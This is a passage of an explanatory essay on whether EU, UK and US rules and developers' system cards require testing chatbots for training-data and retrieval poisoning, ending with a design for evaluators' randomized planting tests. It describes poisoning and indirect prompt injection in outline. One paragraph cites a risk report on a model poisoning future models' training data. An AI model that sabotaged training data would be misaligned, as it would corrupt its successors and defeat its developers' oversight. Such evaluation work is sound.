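The duty hasn't started yet either, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

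Article 15 prescribes neither a test nor a pass mark. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include a measure of effect by dose. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both this article and Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

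Article 55 is more relevant to ordinary chatbots. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The testing duty doesn't mention poisoning. Adversarial testing usually means attacking a finished model with hostile prompts, so under that interpretation a company could comply without ever planting text in a training set.

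The code of practice fills in some details. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance, and OpenAI has signed it. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the text of the safety and security part, which the code's drafters assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Two of its measures are directly relevant to poisoning. One lists ways to gather background information on a risk, including "reviews of training data (e.g. for indications of data poisoning or tampering)", but this is one of eight suggestions, and companies can choose others. The other says companies must check training data for signs of tampering, or do something else that achieves the same aim, to guard against sabotage by insiders. But this measure isn't aimed at strangers who post comments on the web, and looking for suspicious text doesn't show how a model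 would respond to text that the check missed.

Companies that sign the code must also assess four named risks, including "harmful manipulation", which means distorting the beliefs of large populations, particularly where people can't detect the influence. A successful poisoning campaign seems to fit that description. But the code defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an attacker can poison a weak model too. A company could plausibly argue either way about whether it has to test for poisoning.

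The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) includes data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Because of that risk, developers should record how they obtained public training data, such as the address of each page and when they copied it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025). If someone later exposes a network of planted pages, developers can use these records to find which models trained on them. In the United States, the standards agency NIST includes poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which provides common terms but creates no duty to test.

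None of these rules clearly requires a developer to measure how much planted text would change a chatbot's answers.

### What developers report

Companies publish a long safety document, called a system card, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the model's safety, none of which concerns poisoning by outsiders. Its robustness section begins with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the model.

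Prompt injection is the nearest of these to retrieval poisoning. OpenAI reports that the success rate of its defence against indirect injections, which are hidden in other people's content, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a real improvement, but it is little evidence of how well a model handles planted claims. A page that falsely reports the Harlan Bridge's inspection contains no instructions, so a model could ignore every injected command and still summarise that page as fact.

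Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses poisoning by the model itself rather than by outsiders. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and lists the eight pathways to catastrophe it covers, including one in which a model poisons the training data of future models. A check on training data might catch poisoning from either source. But an outsider has to get past the crawler and the filters, while a model working inside the company may have access to curated datasets that no outsider can reach.

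There seems to be no public result of a paired poisoning test on a released chatbot from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A long system card could contain one that is easy to miss, and companies may run tests that they don't publish. Anthropic's researchers took part in the 250-document experiment, which shows that the company takes the problem seriously, but the experiment used models trained for research, not Claude.

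### What outside evaluators would need

An outsider who questions a finished chatbot can find false answers but can't establish how much planted text caused them. The full test requires the developer's crawled pages, filters, training code and post-training data, and enough computing power to train a model. Companies keep nearly all of this secret. Even ordinary results can be hard to reproduce. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline figures depended on internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public, and that this was common across the industry.

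Outsiders can still do parts of the evaluation. They can run public filters on planted text, train small open models in pairs, and give a commercial model a controlled set of search results with and without the planted page. These tests leave out the effect of the company's own pipeline and post-training on the results.

The EU's code provides some of this access. Teams that evaluate a model before release should get "relevant training data" where appropriate, along with enough computing power for long evaluations and repeat runs. Independent outside evaluators, whom companies must normally involve, should get the same. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That is plenty for small paired runs, but only about half the 56 days that the Olmo developers needed to train their larger model, which was far smaller than a leading commercial one. The code lists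 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a particular property, among its examples of evaluation methods. A model poisoned for a test would fit that description, so the code allows for such training but doesn't require it.

An evaluator working inside a company, with access like an employee's, might see the training data but might still be unable to run the full test. The test also requires either computing power for extra training runs or permission to add planted text to a major one.

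Outside evaluators may not need to train the model. They could invent the claims, choose at random which ones to plant, and give the developer only the documents for those. The developer would run its normal pipeline, and the evaluators would withhold the test questions and the unplanted claims until the model was finished. This would prevent the developer from training the model on the test questions or choosing which claims to count after seeing the answers.
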